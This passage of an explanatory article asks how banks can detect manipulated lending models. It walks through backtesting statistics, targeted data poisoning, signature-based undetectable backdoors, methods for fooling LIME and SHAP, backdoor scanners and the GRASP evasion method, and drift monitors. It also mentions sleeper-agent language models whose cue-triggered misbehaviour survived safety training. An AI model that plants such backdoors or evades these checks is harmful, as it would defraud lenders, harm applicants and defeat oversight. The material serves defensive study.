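where p₁ and p₂ are the two default rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For 3.0% and 3.3%, the answer is about 53,000 loans in each period. Halving the error roughly quadruples that number, because the formula squares the difference between the rates.

### Defaults rise and fall together

The formula assumes that borrowers default independently of one another, but in a recession many default at once. *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), written for the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, concluded that there were no really powerful tests for checking a bank's default estimates. Ignoring the link between defaults produces too many false alarms, but a test that allows for it catches only the more obvious errors.

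*Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, a European Banking Authority staff paper by Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), shows how far the alarm level has to rise when defaults are not independent. With 200 borrowers who each have a 5% chance of default, a bank that assumes independence would set the alarm level at a default rate of 7.5%. If borrowers' fortunes have a correlation of 5%, the level rises to 10%. It can reach 13.5% if bad years also have a strong tendency to follow bad years, though the weaker tendency in the paper's own data would add little.

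More loans do not solve this problem. If the expected default rate is 3% and the correlation is again 5%, the paper's formula implies that a bank with an unlimited number of loans and a perfectly accurate model would still see a default rate above 6% in one year out of 20, and above 3.3% in about one year out of three. The figure of 53,000 loans is therefore a best case.

Casellina and colleagues also tested real risk estimates for loans to small and medium-sized companies in the European Union. A test that ignored correlation found that the estimated risk was too low for 16.7% of this lending, by value. Allowing for correlation reduced the share to about 3%. This probably removed many false alarms, but the adjusted test would also have missed real errors of the same size.

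These tests checked only whether defaults exceeded a bank's forecast, so they could not detect an error that made the bank too cautious. The banks' forecasts were also, on average, 1.5 times the actual default rates. If a bank forecasts a 4.5% default rate for loans that default at 3%, the tests would not flag a rise in the actual rate to 3.3%.

### A large error in a small group

Comparing groups of borrowers within the same year removes some of the effect of the economy, since a recession affects most groups. It also helps with errors that a total would hide. Suppose the default rate doubles from 3% to 6% in a group that makes up 2% of loans, and stays the same everywhere else. The overall rate becomes

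0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 6% = 3.06%

The table shows how many loans the bank needs in each period to detect an error, still assuming independent defaults.

| What the bank watches | Change in default rate | Loans needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| All loans, with the error spread evenly | 3.0% → 3.3% | 53,000 |
| All loans, with the error in 2% of them | 3.0% → 3.06% | 1.3 million |
| Only the affected group | 3% → 6% | 750 from the group, or 37,500 in all |
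| 1,000 groups, one of them affected | 3% → 6% | 2,300 from the group, or 115,000 in all |

The last row covers the case where the bank doesn't know which group to watch. If it tested 1,000 groups at the usual 5% level, it would expect about 50 false alarms. To avoid them, it can divide the 5% by 1,000, which raises the 1.96 in the formula to 4.06. It then needs three times as many loans from the group as it would if it knew which group to watch, but still far fewer than if it watched only the total.

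This works only if the affected group is on the bank's list. An attacker might choose a group the bank has not thought of, such as self-employed drivers with short phone contracts. A backdoor is an extreme case because it affects only applications that contain the trigger.

### Poisoning aimed at one group

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tested how much damage an attacker could do to one group without harming the rest. The attacker could not see the training data or change existing records, but had similar data from elsewhere and could add new records. In the main experiments, the attacker picked a group and added records that resembled the group's own but had the wrong label. One dataset held personal details of nearly 49,000 people, which the model used to predict whether each earned more than $50,000 a year.

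The table shows averages for the five worst-hit groups in each dataset when the attacker added as many false records as the group had true ones. The last three rows are for the larger models in the study.

| Data | Accuracy lost in the target group (points) | Accuracy lost elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Income records | 34.3 | 1.4 |
| Pictures of objects | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Pictures of faces | 38.5 | 2.9 |
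| Film reviews | 12.9 | 0.5 |

Most groups suffered less than these. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, a 2023 follow-up, found large differences in vulnerability between groups in the same income data. An attacker who doesn't care which group is harmed can choose a more vulnerable one.

A firm could also detect the losses elsewhere. By the formula above, it would need about 11,300 test cases in each comparison to detect a fall of 1.4 points from the original accuracy of 83.7%. But it would learn only that the model had become slightly worse, not which group had suffered.

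Checking a list of familiar groups might not help much. When Jagielski and colleagues defined groups by education, race and gender, the five worst-hit groups lost an average of 21 points. The 34.3-point loss occurred in groups that an algorithm formed from similar records, and such groups may not have names.

The same study proves that some models are inherently vulnerable because their predictions for each group are based on that group's own records. If n records fall into k groups, at least one group has no more than n ÷ k records, and an attacker can outweigh them by adding about the same number. With 50,000 loan records in 1,000 groups, 50 false records could be enough. The proof does not cover every model, and it assumes that nobody checks the results by hand. In the experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero, even with twice as many false records as true ones. Jagielski and colleagues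 suggest testing the model on carefully labelled cases from each group, which requires some idea of which groups an attacker might choose.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) reports a more extreme result for software that identifies vehicles by sound. After Dahme relabelled 48 lorries as cars, the model classified 95.7% of lorries as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Lorries made up only 2.7% of the recordings, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points, provided the model did not get worse at identifying other vehicles. However, if the original model had been good at recognising lorries, the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. The unchanged accuracy suggests that the model was already bad at recognising lorries, or that it improved on other vehicles. The training data also included only about 182 lorries.

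General tests of a language model can miss a targeted bias in the same way. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes models trained on harmless-looking text that carried a hidden bias. In one test, about social and economic status, the share of answers that another model judged biased rose from 18.8% to 80.4%. Scores on general tests of reasoning and coding typically moved by no more than 0.1 points.

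### Applicants the bank turned away

The bank eventually learns whether its borrowers repay, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where nobody can find out whether a defendant kept in jail would have returned to court. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions of the system it is meant to improve. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that lenders also lack outcomes for applicants who turn down the bank's offer.

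Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications and approves 6,000, of which 180 end in default. The default rate for all applicants would be 1.8% if none of the 4,000 refused applicants would have defaulted, and 41.8% if all of them would have. The bank's records are consistent with any rate in this range. If the refused applicants had a real risk of 12%, the bank was right to refuse them. If their risk was 4%, the bank would have earned an average of $100 on each loan, or $400,000 in total, but its records will never show the mistake.

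Outcomes can be missing for most of the data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled 390,644 applications made to the online lender LendingClub in 2012. Only 53,367 had outcomes, and the other 86% were rejected.

As the nurses example showed, the gap hides wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, 2021) describes how a lender's model can "get stuck" in this way and never correct its wrongful refusals.

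The bank can still see that it approves fewer nurses than last year, because counting approvals doesn't require outcomes, but it doesn't know whether the nurses it refused would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that when outcomes are known only for accepted applicants, neither a model's average error nor differences between groups that depend on outcomes can be determined without further assumptions. Comparing only accepted applicants doesn't solve this, because it leaves out any unfairness among those refused, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains.

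Lenders try to fill the gap by estimating how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examined a German bank's records of 9,780 applications, 4,000 approvals and 169 defaults, and concluded that the data could not identify what the method was supposed to correct. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail even when the records include everything the decision-makers knew. One such correction gives extra weight to borrowers who resemble the refused applicants, but a bank that refuses every nurse has no nurses among its borrowers to give extra weight to.

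A lender can also mistake a model's agreement with its past decisions for proof that those decisions were right. In *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of loans to small Malaysian businesses, a model trained on approved applicants rated 256 of 264 rejected ones as high risk. *AI-BAAM* treats this as a sign that the rejections were not arbitrary. But a model trained on the lender's past approvals may repeat the lender's mistakes, so the model and the rejections could agree even if somebody had biased both. A lender would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse, for example at random, to learn whether they would repay.

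### Labels that arrive too late

Even for approved loans, the bank must wait twelve months to learn the outcome. Suppose it makes 53,000 loans a year, and on 1 January a manipulation begins that raises the default rate from 3.0% to 3.3%. To detect the rise, the bank needs outcomes for 53,000 affected loans. It takes a year to make those loans and another year for the last outcomes to arrive. By then the bank has made about 106,000 loans under the manipulated model, some 320 of which will default because of it. Each extra default turns a gain of $500 into a loss of $9,500, so the total cost is about $3.2 million.

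The bank can find a large error quickly by watching early defaults, but these are too rare to reveal one this small without a long wait. If a quarter of defaults happen within three months, the bank would be looking for a rise from 0.75% to 0.825%. Detecting that rise takes about 218,000 loans in each period, or four years of lending.

### A downturn or an attack?

When the bank finally sees that defaults have risen, it still has to work out why. As the recession and the crooked broker showed, two causes can produce identical figures. More figures of the same kind would not help, which follows from the rule for updating beliefs:

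odds of attack after the data = odds before × (probability of the data under attack ÷ probability under a downturn)

If both causes make the data equally likely, the fraction in brackets equals 1 and the odds stay the same. If downturns cause such a rise 50 times as often as attacks do, the bank should blame the economy, and it will be right 50 times out of 51. An attacker who imitates a downturn, or waits for a real one, benefits from that sensible judgement.

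Comparing groups gives the bank some evidence. A national recession usually affects many groups, so a rise in defaults among nurses alone probably has another cause, such as a hospital closure or an attack. The Basel Committee studies also recommend comparing a bank's estimates with those from other sources. If nurses default more often at every lender, an attack on one bank is unlikely to be the reason. A rise at only one bank is unlikely to come from a recession, but the bank may have a software fault or may have advertised to a different kind of nurse. To distinguish these causes from an attack, the bank needs evidence about how the applications arrived, and after two years the broker who sent them may have closed.

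### Too small to see, too small to matter?

An error that takes 1.3 million loans to detect may not be worth detecting. Casellina and colleagues estimated what would happen if EU banks corrected all the estimates that had failed their tests. The banks' combined Tier 1 capital ratio, which compares their core capital with their risk-weighted assets, would fall by only 0.04 to 0.10 percentage points, from about 15.7%. Some banks would see much larger effects. On the test that ignores correlation, one bank's ratio would have fallen by nearly 1.4 percentage points on average over the eight years.

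The example bank earns about $200 per loan at a default rate of 3%, or $10.6 million a year on 53,000 loans. A rise of 0.3 percentage points in that rate costs it $1.6 million a year, or 15% of its profit. A rise of 0.06 points costs $320,000, or 3% of profit. The bank could reasonably ignore a rise of 0.006 points, which costs $32,000.

A smaller error can cause a larger total loss because it takes longer to detect. The loss on each loan shrinks in proportion to the error, but the number of loans needed to detect the error grows with the inverse square of its size. An error of 0.3 points costs about $1.6 million over the 53,000 loans it takes to detect, while an error of 0.06 points costs about $7.7 million over 1.3 million loans. The example bank would need 24 years to make that many loans, but a very large lender might make them in one year.

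A small change in the average can also hide a large effect on a small group. If the bank wrongly refuses 500 nurses out of 100,000 applicants, its approval rate falls by half a percentage point. At a default risk of 3%, it gives up $100,000 in profit, while the nurses go without a loan or pay more elsewhere. In the income experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, one attack reduced the model's accuracy from 91.4% to 76.7% for Black women whose education ended with high school.

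A loss that is minor for the bank can be a good income for a criminal. If the default rate on 53,000 loans rises from 3.00% to 3.06%, about 32 more loans default. If one gang took out all 32 and the bank lost $9,500 on each, the gang could keep about $300,000.

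## Can examining a model reveal a hidden backdoor?

If a bank finds nothing wrong in its results, it can inspect the model itself. It can run test applications, read the code and parameters, or use software that searches for backdoor triggers. These checks matter most when somebody else trained the model, because the trainer may have built in a backdoor that does not affect ordinary applications.

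In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that such checks can fail. In their example, a bank pays a company, Snoogle, to train a model that decides on loans from a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds it as accurate as promised. But Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. Snoogle then sells this service to applicants.

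### A trigger that only one party can produce

The simplest such backdoor is a password. Suppose the model approves any application that contains a certain code of 128 binary digits. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible codes, so a bank that tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. However, anyone who saw an application containing the code could copy it into another.

A digital signature solves this problem for Snoogle. It uses two keys: a secret one that produces signatures and a public one that can check them but cannot produce them. The backdoor then works as follows:

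1. Snoogle signs the main contents of a customer's application with the secret key.
2. It hides the signature in details that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the amounts.
3. The model, which contains only the public key, checks every application for a valid signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. Otherwise it gives its usual answer.

A signature fits only the application it was made for, so copying it to another does not work. Without the secret key, no practical search can find a single application on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even if the searcher can read the model's code. The proof covers every kind of model, provided only that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but all digital signatures depend on them.

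Someone who reads the code may still notice that the model checks for signatures, even though they cannot forge one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide the check, although they think an attacker sometimes could. The signature also has to fit in the model's input. A common type has 512 binary digits, or about 154 decimal digits, which is too many to fit into the cents of a loan request. A model that reads scanned payslips or long account histories gives an attacker much more room.

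### When the inspector can see everything

The stronger result in the same paper applies to two simple kinds of model and covers the case where an inspector has the model's full description and its training data. One kind, called random Fourier features, uses many random numbers to turn each application into wave-like features, then learns how much weight to give each one.

Snoogle can train this model with exactly the data and method that the bank prescribes. It cheats only by hiding a pattern in the random numbers it draws. Someone who knows the pattern can reverse the decision on any application by adding a small, fixed change, which reverses every feature. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, the bank would have to solve lattice problems, which are puzzles about finding short distances in grids with many dimensions. Some modern encryption relies on the assumption that no computer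 can solve them in a reasonable time. The proof for the other model, a neural network with a single hidden layer, relies on the same assumption about a different problem, finding a faint pattern in random data.

Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can reuse that change, so both backdoors have the same weakness as the password. The proof also doesn't cover decision trees, which many lenders use, or networks that are trained for a long time after random initialization. Whether this kind of backdoor would survive such training is an open question.

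The signature backdoor can survive further training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that the standard training method no longer changes it. A bank that tried to update such a model ought to become suspicious when the training had no effect.

The theorem therefore shows that a skilled, dishonest trainer can build a backdoor that the bank cannot find. It does not show that every backdoor is undetectable, although the paper's summary calls detection "impossible" without that qualification. An outsider who can only poison the data has much less control than Snoogle, and the paper suggests that existing statistical checks would probably expose backdoors made that way.

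### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank may be able to remove a backdoor it cannot detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The paper's method avoids querying the model directly about the suspicious case.

A simplified version shows how this can work. Suppose the true risk of default, in percent, follows a straight-line rule:

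risk = 11 − 0.2 × (monthly income ÷ $100) + 0.1 × (monthly debt payments ÷ $100)

An applicant with an income of $3,000 and payments of $500 has a risk of 5.5%, above the bank's limit of 5%. Snoogle has doctored the application with a trigger that would make the model put the risk at 1%. Instead of scoring this application directly, the bank has the model score two imaginary applicants whose incomes and payments average to the real applicant's. One has an income of $4,100 and payments of $200, and the other has an income of $1,900 and payments of $800. Neither imaginary application contains the trigger. The model estimates their risks at 3% and 8%, which average to 5.5%. The bank repeats this with other random pairs so that a few wrong answers cannot decide the result.

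The average is guaranteed to be right only if the true rule is close to a straight line. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove results for polynomial curves and for a class of yes-or-no rules that includes short decision trees. They call their evidence preliminary. If default risk were so simple, the bank could probably train an adequate model itself, so the method is useful only where training one would cost more than using the method. The method also assumes that the model is accurate on most ordinary cases. If the model understated everybody's risk by half a point, the answers for the imaginary applicants would also be half a point too low.

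An earlier remedy, from the 2022 paper, is to make several copies of an application, add random noise to each, and average the model's answers. This works if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but an attacker who knows how much noise the bank adds can make the change larger.

### Backdoors in loan and insurance data

Most experiments on financial data use poisoned records, so they test a weaker attacker than Snoogle. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) attacked neural networks designed for tables, on data that included 589,000 loans. The triggers were chosen values in one to three columns. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, 2024), written partly by staff of the German insurer Debeka, tested models that predict health insurance claims and detect car insurance fraud. *CatBack*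 (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) developed a trigger that can alter categories, such as job type, as well as numbers, and tested it on five datasets, including ones on card fraud, bank marketing and personal incomes.

| Study | Data poisoned | Results on clean cases | Effect of the attack | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleiter and colleagues | Up to 3% | Almost unchanged | Success rate near 100% in most tests | One detector mostly worked until the attacker adapted |
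| Kühlem and colleagues, health claims | One record added to 11,123 (0.009%) | No noticeable change | Halved the predicted claim for that record | Simpler decision trees resisted a little better |
| Kühlem and colleagues, car fraud | Usually 200 or more added to 12,335 (1.6%) | Unchanged | Turned "fraud" into "no fraud" for the added record; varied copies mostly failed | Much more complex decision trees were easier to attack |
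| Tajalli and colleagues | 1% to 10% | Similar in most tests | Success rate above 90% in most tests, even at 1% | Two detectors found nothing; others had mixed results |

The striking health insurance result partly reflects a model memorising one unusual record. Kühlem and colleagues also tested altered versions of the record that shared only the chosen pattern, such as a disease, a city and a job. The predicted claims for these also fell quickly, but by less. The study measured changes in predictions, not attack success rates, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the other two. The fraud model may have resisted because it was small and classified nearly half of all claims as fraudulent.

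Using these backdoors in practice would be harder. An applicant cannot easily change their age or city to match a trigger. The *CatBack* trigger can alter any column, including race and family relationship in the income data, so a real applicant might be unable to match it. A company that deletes duplicate records would also remove an attack that adds the same record many times.

Some of the success figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. With 1% of the card data poisoned, the *CatBack* trigger led XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree program, to label 99.87% of transactions genuine. But about 99.8% of transactions in that dataset are genuine, and the study's definition of success does not exclude them, so a trigger that did nothing could score almost as high. The reverse attack is better evidence, because the trigger made the model label 99.93% of transactions fraudulent when only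 about 0.2% are. Overall accuracy is an equally poor check on this dataset, since a model that labelled every transaction genuine would be right about 99.8% of the time.

### Defences against poisoned records

A bank that holds the training data can search it for poisoned rows. One method, Spectral Signatures, compares the model's internal activity on each row and looks for a group that stands out. It separated poisoned from clean rows in most of the tests by Pleiter and colleagues, but it mostly failed when they chose trigger values that were common among genuine cases with the desired label. Against the attack in *CatBack*, it failed in more than three-quarters of cases, even though Tajalli and colleagues gave it the share of the data that was poisoned.

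General programs for finding unusual rows did worse. The income data contained 520 poisoned rows and 25,528 clean ones. Isolation Forest, a common program, flagged 520 rows, all of them clean. Another, DBSCAN, flagged 18% of the poisoned rows (94) but also 56% of the clean ones (14,204).

Repairing the model sometimes worked. In fine-pruning, the defender removes parts of a neural network that ordinary cases hardly use, then trains it briefly on clean data. In one test by Pleiter and colleagues, this reduced the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 4.2% and lowered accuracy by about three points. *CatBack* reports in its summary that fine-pruning failed against its attack, but its detailed results are mixed. For one type of network trained on the card data, the success rate fell to 0.15%, roughly the share of transactions that really are fraudulent. For another type, it stayed at 91%. A defender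 who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the success rate, and so cannot tell whether fine-pruning has worked.

Retraining also had uneven effects. Tajalli and colleagues changed a quarter of the columns in a quarter of the training rows to imitate drift, then retrained the models. On the income data, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 19% for one network but rose from 93% to 99% for another. They also uploaded poisoned data to Google's commercial service for training models. The attack succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, and the service gave no warning.

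### Explanations that mislead

A bank might also check which facts drive the model's decisions. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, estimate this by changing the details of an application and measuring how the score changes. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how a dishonest supplier can deceive both tools. The altered applications are often implausible, such as one from a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. A supplier can build a model that recognises these artificial cases and applies a harmless rule to them, while applying a biased rule to real people. The tool's explanation then describes the harmless rule.

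The researchers built models that judged people in the COMPAS data by race and people in German credit records by gender. The explanation tools often pointed to irrelevant features instead. The obvious fix is to test the model on more realistic artificial cases. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, instead looked for answers that were out of line with those the model gave to similar real cases. They reported that this exposed the deception for both tools. Their method works against this particular trick, but a supplier who knows the test could look for a way around it.

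An accurate explanation can also miss a backdoor. When Pleiter and colleagues ranked the columns by importance before and after poisoning, the order hardly changed. Their trigger used columns that were already important, and a ranking based on ordinary cases reveals little about how the model behaves when the trigger appears. An explanation of the decision on one doctored application might reveal more, if the bank had a reason to examine that application.

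### Scanners for whole models

The largest test of backdoor detection is TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. From 2020, research teams competed to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's parameters. It is fast, and works best on small models when the inspector has similar models to compare them with. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that would produce a suspicious result in many cases. It is slower but was arguably more successful, especially for larger models.

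The teams measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect scanner gets 1.

| Scanner | What it examined | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 3,839 language-processing models, about half of them backdoored | About 0.9 |
| ODSCAN | Models that find objects in pictures, in two competition rounds | 0.951 and 0.926 |
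| BAIT | 125 large language models, about half of them backdoored | 0.98 on average; 1.00 in the competition |

These figures come from the teams that built the scanners, and they are not detection rates. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed two bell curves of equal width, a scanner with an area of 0.9, set to raise false alarms on 5% of clean models, would catch about 57% of backdoored ones. If a bank used that scanner on 1,000 models, ten of them backdoored, it would catch about six of the ten and raise about 50 false alarms. An alarm was far more likely to be right in the competition than it would be in ordinary use, because about half the competition's models were backdoored.

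Clean models can also contain flaws that look like backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans, and they arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut, such as linking cows with grass. A loan model might approve every applicant who names a certain employer, because the few such borrowers on record all repaid. A scanner that flagged this model would have found a real weakness that nobody planted.

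BAIT's perfect score is compatible with the report's conclusion that large language models remain an unsolved problem, because BAIT looks for a particular kind of backdoor. It searches for a fixed sentence that the model is unusually likely to complete once it has the first word. The backdoored models in its tests had learned to produce such sentences, which were 5 to 20 words long in most of the tests. Reese and colleagues warn of newer attacks triggered by an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. If a backdoor made a loan summary slightly more favourable in different words each time, BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find.

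Attackers can also design backdoors to resist scanners. One of the TrojAI teams developed a method called GRASP, which makes a model's response change more abruptly near the trigger. This makes the trigger harder to find for the many scanners that search by following gradual changes in the response. Scanners that did well on one kind of model also often failed on another, so a bank could not assume that a scanner that worked on image models would work on models that process loan records.

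Finding the trigger helps defenders remove a backdoor, but does not guarantee its removal. One team used recovered triggers to reduce an attack's success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. The final report still calls complete removal unsolved, because a defender cannot be sure that nothing remains. It also cites research on "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave on a cue. In that research, safety training failed to remove the behaviour and sometimes taught the models to recognise the cue better.

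A model that rates all self-employed applicants half a point too risky has no trigger for a scanner to find, so the bank would have to look for that error in the model's results.

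## How do drift monitors work?

A bank would normally use drift detectors to find an error of this kind. It can apply them to the model's inputs, such as applicants' debts, or to its outputs, such as scores and approval rates. Once outcomes are known, the bank can also monitor the model's errors. If it cannot wait that long, it can estimate the errors from the model's predicted probabilities.

This choice determines which changes the bank can find. As the recession example showed, concept drift may not appear in the inputs. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, added artificial drift to a set of about 590,000 payment transactions. Monitors that used no labels detected the covariate drift in every test, but they missed concept drift when the payments stayed the same.

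*Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) distinguishes four patterns of change, which differ in speed and in whether they recur. In sudden drift, defaults might jump after a factory closes. In gradual drift, a new kind of borrower might slowly become more common. In incremental drift, everybody's debts might rise slightly each month. In recurring drift, an old pattern returns at irregular times. Gradual drift is hard to detect early because the first unusual cases look like random noise.

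### Comparing two sets of applications

To calculate the population stability index, a bank divides its applicants into bands. For each band, e is its share of applicants in the reference period and a is its share now:

PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that 50% of applicants used to have low debts, 30% medium debts and 20% high debts, and that the shares are now 45%, 32% and 23%. The three terms are

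(0.45 − 0.50) × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.50) = 0.0053
(0.32 − 0.30) × ln(0.32 ÷ 0.30) = 0.0013
(0.23 − 0.20) × ln(0.23 ÷ 0.20) = 0.0042

and the PSI is about 0.011. Banks customarily raise an alarm at 0.2, which in this example would take a shift to roughly 30%, 33% and 37%. If the bands default at rates of 2%, 3% and 5%, the small shift raises the overall default rate from 2.90% to 3.01%. The shift that triggers the alarm would raise it to 3.44% and cost the bank about a quarter of its profit.

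The figure of 0.2 is a rule of thumb. Solozobov calls it the most common signal in financial services, but says it has no theoretical basis or known error rate. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) attributes a similar rule to an earlier text by Lewis. Under Lewis's rule, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, and one above 0.25 means a substantial change.

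Neither rule adjusts for the number of applications or bands. If the reference shares are exact, chance alone would push the PSI above about 0.0006 in 5% of comparisons with three bands and 10,000 applications. A PSI of 0.011 would then be clear evidence of a real change, but too low to trigger the customary alarm. With ten bands and 100 applications, chance alone would push the PSI above about 0.17 in 5% of comparisons, which is close to the customary alarm threshold.

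The bands can also hide a change. If a band runs from $2,000 to $3,000 and many applicants with incomes of $2,500 start to claim $2,900, the PSI for income stays at zero. Du Pisanie and colleagues therefore recommend testing the original figures as well as the bands. They also recommend looking at each input separately, since two changes can cancel out in the average score.

A bank can test the original figures with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the debt example, 50% of applicants used to be in the lowest band and 80% in the lowest two. Those shares are now 45% and 77%, so the largest gap is 5 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm if the gap is larger than chance would normally produce. At the usual 5% significance level, the limit is about 1.9 points for two samples of 10,000 and 6.1 points for two samples of 1,000.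 The test needs values with a natural order, such as incomes or scores, so it does not suit categories such as "branch" and "online".

With enough data, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect a change too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of two samples of 100,000 customers each, where the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. They calculate that chance would produce such a gap only 0.15% of the time. That figure treats the first sample as exact. Allowing for chance in both samples raises it to about 2.5%, which would still trigger an alarm at the 5% level. They suggest setting the alarm limit by the size of the change instead. One version uses the largest relative change in any band, which is 15% in the debt example. The bank sets a lower limit for a model that could lose it more money.

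*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole records, or even texts. It requires a rule for how similar two records are, which statisticians call a kernel:

MMD = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If nothing has changed, new records should resemble the old ones as much as the old ones resemble each other, and the result should be close to zero. Suppose two applicants have a similarity of 1 if they are in the same debt band and 0 if not. The example then gives 0.3800 + 0.3578 − 2 × 0.3670 = 0.0038. To check whether chance could explain this difference, the bank can mix the two samples, split them at random many times, and count how often the random groups differ at least as much as the original samples. With a suitable kernel, MMD can also detect that young applicants now claim high incomes,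 even if neither the distribution of age nor that of income has changed.

PSI, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and MMD compare two batches of data. They work well for a sudden change between the batches, and can also detect slow drift if the bank keeps the original reference. If the bank replaces the reference with last month's data every month, each step may be too small to trigger an alarm. A real change in the inputs may be harmless. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that checks everybody's credit record for marketing. This adds one credit enquiry to each person's file, so a model that counts enquiries rates each person as riskier, although their actual risk has not changed.

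### Adding up small errors

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time. Suppose that outcomes for about 4,400 loans arrive each month, and the bank expects 3.0% of them to be defaults. It allows another 0.15 points for ordinary variation and keeps a total S:

S this month = max(0, S last month + default rate − 3.0 − 0.15)

In normal months the total, S, usually stays near zero. If a manipulation raises the default rate to 3.3%, S grows by an average of 0.15 a month and reaches an alarm level of 1 after about seven months. The first affected outcomes arrive a year after the loans are made, so the alarm would come about 19 months after the manipulation began. This test is faster than comparing two yearly groups of 53,000 loans, mainly because it assumes the bank knows the normal rate exactly.

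The Page-Hinkley test works much like CUSUM, but compares new results with the average of past ones instead of a fixed target. It raises an alarm when the running total of the differences rises far enough above its lowest point. Both tests are suited to detecting small, lasting changes. But if a change is very slow, the Page-Hinkley average moves with it and hides part of it.

The *Drift Detection Method* (DDM) monitors a model's error rate p, the share of cases it gets wrong. It stores the values of p and its standard deviation s from the point when their sum was lowest. In the usual version, it gives a warning when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by twice the stored s, and an alarm at three times. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, explain how such signals can control retraining. After the warning,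 the system starts saving recent cases, and after the alarm it replaces the old model with one trained on them.

DDM works best for sudden, large changes. Suppose a fraud model has misclassified 5% of 10,000 payments, so s is 0.22 percentage points and the alarm level for p + s is 5.65%. If the error rate jumps to 8%, the alarm will sound after about 1,700 more payments. If it rises only to 5.5%, the alarm will probably never sound, because p moves towards 5.5% while s shrinks. According to Korycki and Krawczyk, a variant called EDDM measures the distance between consecutive errors instead, which makes it better at finding slow changes but less sensitive to sudden ones.

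A bank could instead compare the latest results with an older group of fixed size, but a small group makes the comparison noisy and a large one makes it slow to react. *Adaptive windowing*, or ADWIN, adjusts the size of the group. It splits the stored results into an older and a newer part at different points. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and drops the oldest results. While nothing changes, the group keeps growing, which lets ADWIN detect smaller differences. It suits sudden changes and fairly fast gradual ones, but slow changes are harder to detect because they leave only a small difference between the two parts.

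### Why frequent checks raise false alarms

With any detector, faster detection means more false alarms. In the CUSUM example, an alarm level of 1 produces a false alarm about once every 40 years on average, if defaults are independent. If the bank halves the level, it will detect the rise to 3.3% in about four months instead of seven, but a false alarm will occur about once every four years. A bank with 100 such monitors could then expect about two false alarms a month. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, warn that monitoring many measures can overwhelm engineers with alerts and still miss important changes.

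Repeating one test many times raises false alarms just as testing many groups does. Suppose the bank runs a test every day for 30 days, each time on new data, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

The bank could again divide the 5% by the number of tests, but it might not know in advance how many it will run. If each test reuses earlier data, the results tend to agree, so the correction is stricter than necessary and slows detection.

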